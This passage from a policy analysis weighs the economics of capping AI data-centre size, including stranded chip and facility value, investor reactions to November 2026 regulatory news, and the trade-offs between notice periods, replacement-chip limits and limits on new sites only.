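Some supporters of limits on AI worry that each new campus makes a later cap harder to pass. The cap would cost more companies, lenders and local governments money, and the companies would have more to spend on lobbying against it.

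Barnett makes part of this argument. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to developing more advanced AI. He observes that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will continue to improve, and he thinks society's growing dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse. He also expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, but he considers their influence reversible. The paper does not discuss pensions, local taxes or how long chips last.

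The size of the industry also matters, because an AI treaty would threaten far more wealth than the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares the Protocol with a proposed AI treaty. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, whereas Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion. The comparison is rough, because one figure measures a market and the other the value of a company.

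Many people hold AI shares through their pensions. After AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, President Trump told Americans that their retirement accounts had shrunk and blamed the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, according to 凤凰网's *超级AI禁令吓崩全球科技，一场选举打翻AI牛市* (2026). A politician could make the same complaint about a cap, even if stranded assets accounted for only a small part of the fall in share value.

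Governments can also have a direct financial interest. A county that relies on property tax from a campus would lose income if the owner removed half the equipment. The US government bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Abu Dhabi's G42, which has state investors, owns the Stargate campus under construction in the United Arab Emirates. But tax income does not guarantee public support. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that midterm voters backed limits on data centres.

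The main reply to the lock-in argument is that chips do not last long, so the owner of an AI campus has to decide every few years whether to buy another set. The five largest campuses would have cost about $168 billion at Epoch AI's rate. If their owners bought no more equipment, and the chips lost 30% of their value each year, the remaining value would fall quickly:

| Years without new spending | Chips | Facilities | Total |
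|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $115bn | $53bn | $168bn |
| 3 | $39bn | $45bn | $85bn |
| 5 | $19bn | $40bn | $59bn |

The table treats everything as new at the start, so the actual values would be somewhat lower.

Waiting for the chips to age reduces the total at risk only if spending slows. If the industry doubled its spending every year, each year's spending would be slightly more than all earlier years combined, and most of the chips would always be nearly new. Spending by the five largest American buyers roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026, so waiting would not currently reduce the total. Buildings, leases and power contracts also outlast the chips.

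However, the companies need outside financing to keep spending at this rate. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If lenders and shareholders expected a cap, they could slow construction before any law took effect.

### Signs that investors price regulation

Investors may already be demanding higher returns because they fear regulation, but the evidence so far does not separate this fear from their other worries.

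The clearest market reaction came on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, and an index of semiconductor companies fell 12%. 凤凰网 reports these falls in individual shares:

| Company | Main link to AI | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | memory chips | over 17% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | 9.2% |
| CoreWeave | chip rental | over 9% |
| Oracle | owner of the chips at Abilene | over 7% |
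| Meta | owner of the chips at Prometheus | 3.8% |
| Microsoft | owner of the Fairwater chips | 3.5% |
| Amazon | owner of the chips at New Carlisle | 2.0% |

News reports explain the fall in US stocks differently. 金融界's *超级AI禁令引发美股大跌，AI 监管风暴会冲击A股吗？* (2026) attributes it to a post by Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wanted Democrats to pause advanced AI and ban artificial superintelligence. It adds that earlier bills to ban superintelligence had not got past committee. 凤凰网 puts more weight on the election, which gave Democrats both houses of Congress. Stanciuc links the fall to the votes on data centres.

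Shares in equipment suppliers fell further than shares in the largest campus owners, which would make sense if investors expected fewer orders rather than a law closing existing sites. But Amazon and Microsoft also have large businesses outside AI, which would soften the effect of bad news about their campuses. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which depend more on computing contracts, fell by at least 7%.

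None of these reports isolates the effect of proposed regulation. Sen and von Schickfus could compare German utilities with the wider stock market and follow one policy through several announcements. In November 2026, however, the election, the local votes and Ansari's post all came within two days, and AI shares made up enough of the market to pull down any general index.

A simulation in *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (2019) suggests one reason investors' views could change suddenly. In each simulated month, the government may introduce a strong climate policy. It becomes much more likely to do so once nearly all of the 1,000 investors expect it, so their beliefs can help bring the policy about.

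Bond prices are also hard to interpret. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to give investors large concessions to raise money. It presents this as a sign of tougher markets for borrowers with lower credit ratings. Lenders could have been worried about regulation, but also about construction delays, falling rents or the amount of debt already on sale.

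Companies' stock-market filings are also of limited help, because they typically list new regulation among many risks without giving its probability or likely cost. A better test would compare similar bonds from the same borrower, some backed by a site above a proposed limit and others by a site below it. If the gap between their yields widened whenever the proposal advanced, lenders would probably be pricing in the risk of a cap.

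Even then, a lack of reaction would not prove that investors thought a cap would be harmless. They might doubt that the law would pass or, like RWE's shareholders, expect the government to compensate them.

### Reducing stranded value and the cost of delay

A legislature can reduce stranded value by giving owners notice, limiting replacement chips or applying a cap only to new sites. Each choice gives owners more time to use large campuses.

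| Design | Capital stranded | Delay before the limit applies to existing sites |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate one-gigawatt cap | 283 MW, plus surplus unfinished halls | none |
| 18 months' notice, construction allowed | up to about 2,700 MW at three sites | 18 months, during which the sites grow |
| 18 months' notice, no new capacity above the cap | 283 MW of older equipment, plus surplus unfinished halls | 18 months |
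| Limit on replacement chips | few chips, but surplus facilities | up to about five years |
| Limit on new sites only | unfinished projects | no limit on existing sites |

Advance notice of a cap saves owners less if they can sell their surplus chips. For the 283 megawatts now above a one-gigawatt cap, waiting 18 months without further construction would reduce the stranded value from about $4.1 billion to $3.4 billion if owners could sell the chips, and from about $9.7 billion to $7.4 billion if nobody could use them. Notice would also give smaller sites time to prepare space for the chips, which could raise the chips' resale price.

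A limit on replacement chips strands much less investment than an immediate cut, as the worked example showed, but owners could weaken it by replacing all their chips just before it took effect or by running old chips longer than usual. A legislature could prevent both by basing the limit on the equipment installed when the bill was introduced and setting a final date for removing that equipment.

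A limit on new sites would protect existing owners' investments, much as the rules on new power plants do in the model by Rozenberg and colleagues. It would also shield those owners from competition and encourage developers to finish projects before the deadline. New York's moratorium spares fully permitted projects, so a similar rule announced in advance could cause a rush for permits.

The harm from delay depends on the reason for the cap. If the aim is to protect local water or electricity supplies, 18 months' notice means 18 more months of heavy use. If the aim is to prevent a dangerous AI system, a single training run during the notice period could produce one. Barnett argues that nobody could reliably verify that a company had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

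Software progress can also weaken a cap during the notice period. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 3, reaching the same capability would take about a fifth as much computing by the end of an 18-month notice period. A limit that looked strict when it passed could therefore be too loose by the time it applied.

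Letting owners move surplus chips to smaller sites reduces their losses but could make AI harder to monitor. Barnett recommends keeping chips in a few large data centres, where governments can find them more easily. A very low cap would spread the same chips over hundreds of sites.

The SAFE AI Act deals with part of the delay by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous AI almost immediately, while most of its other measures take effect after 18 months. A facility cap could be phased in similarly. Stopping one model would strand little equipment if the owner could use the same chips for other work.
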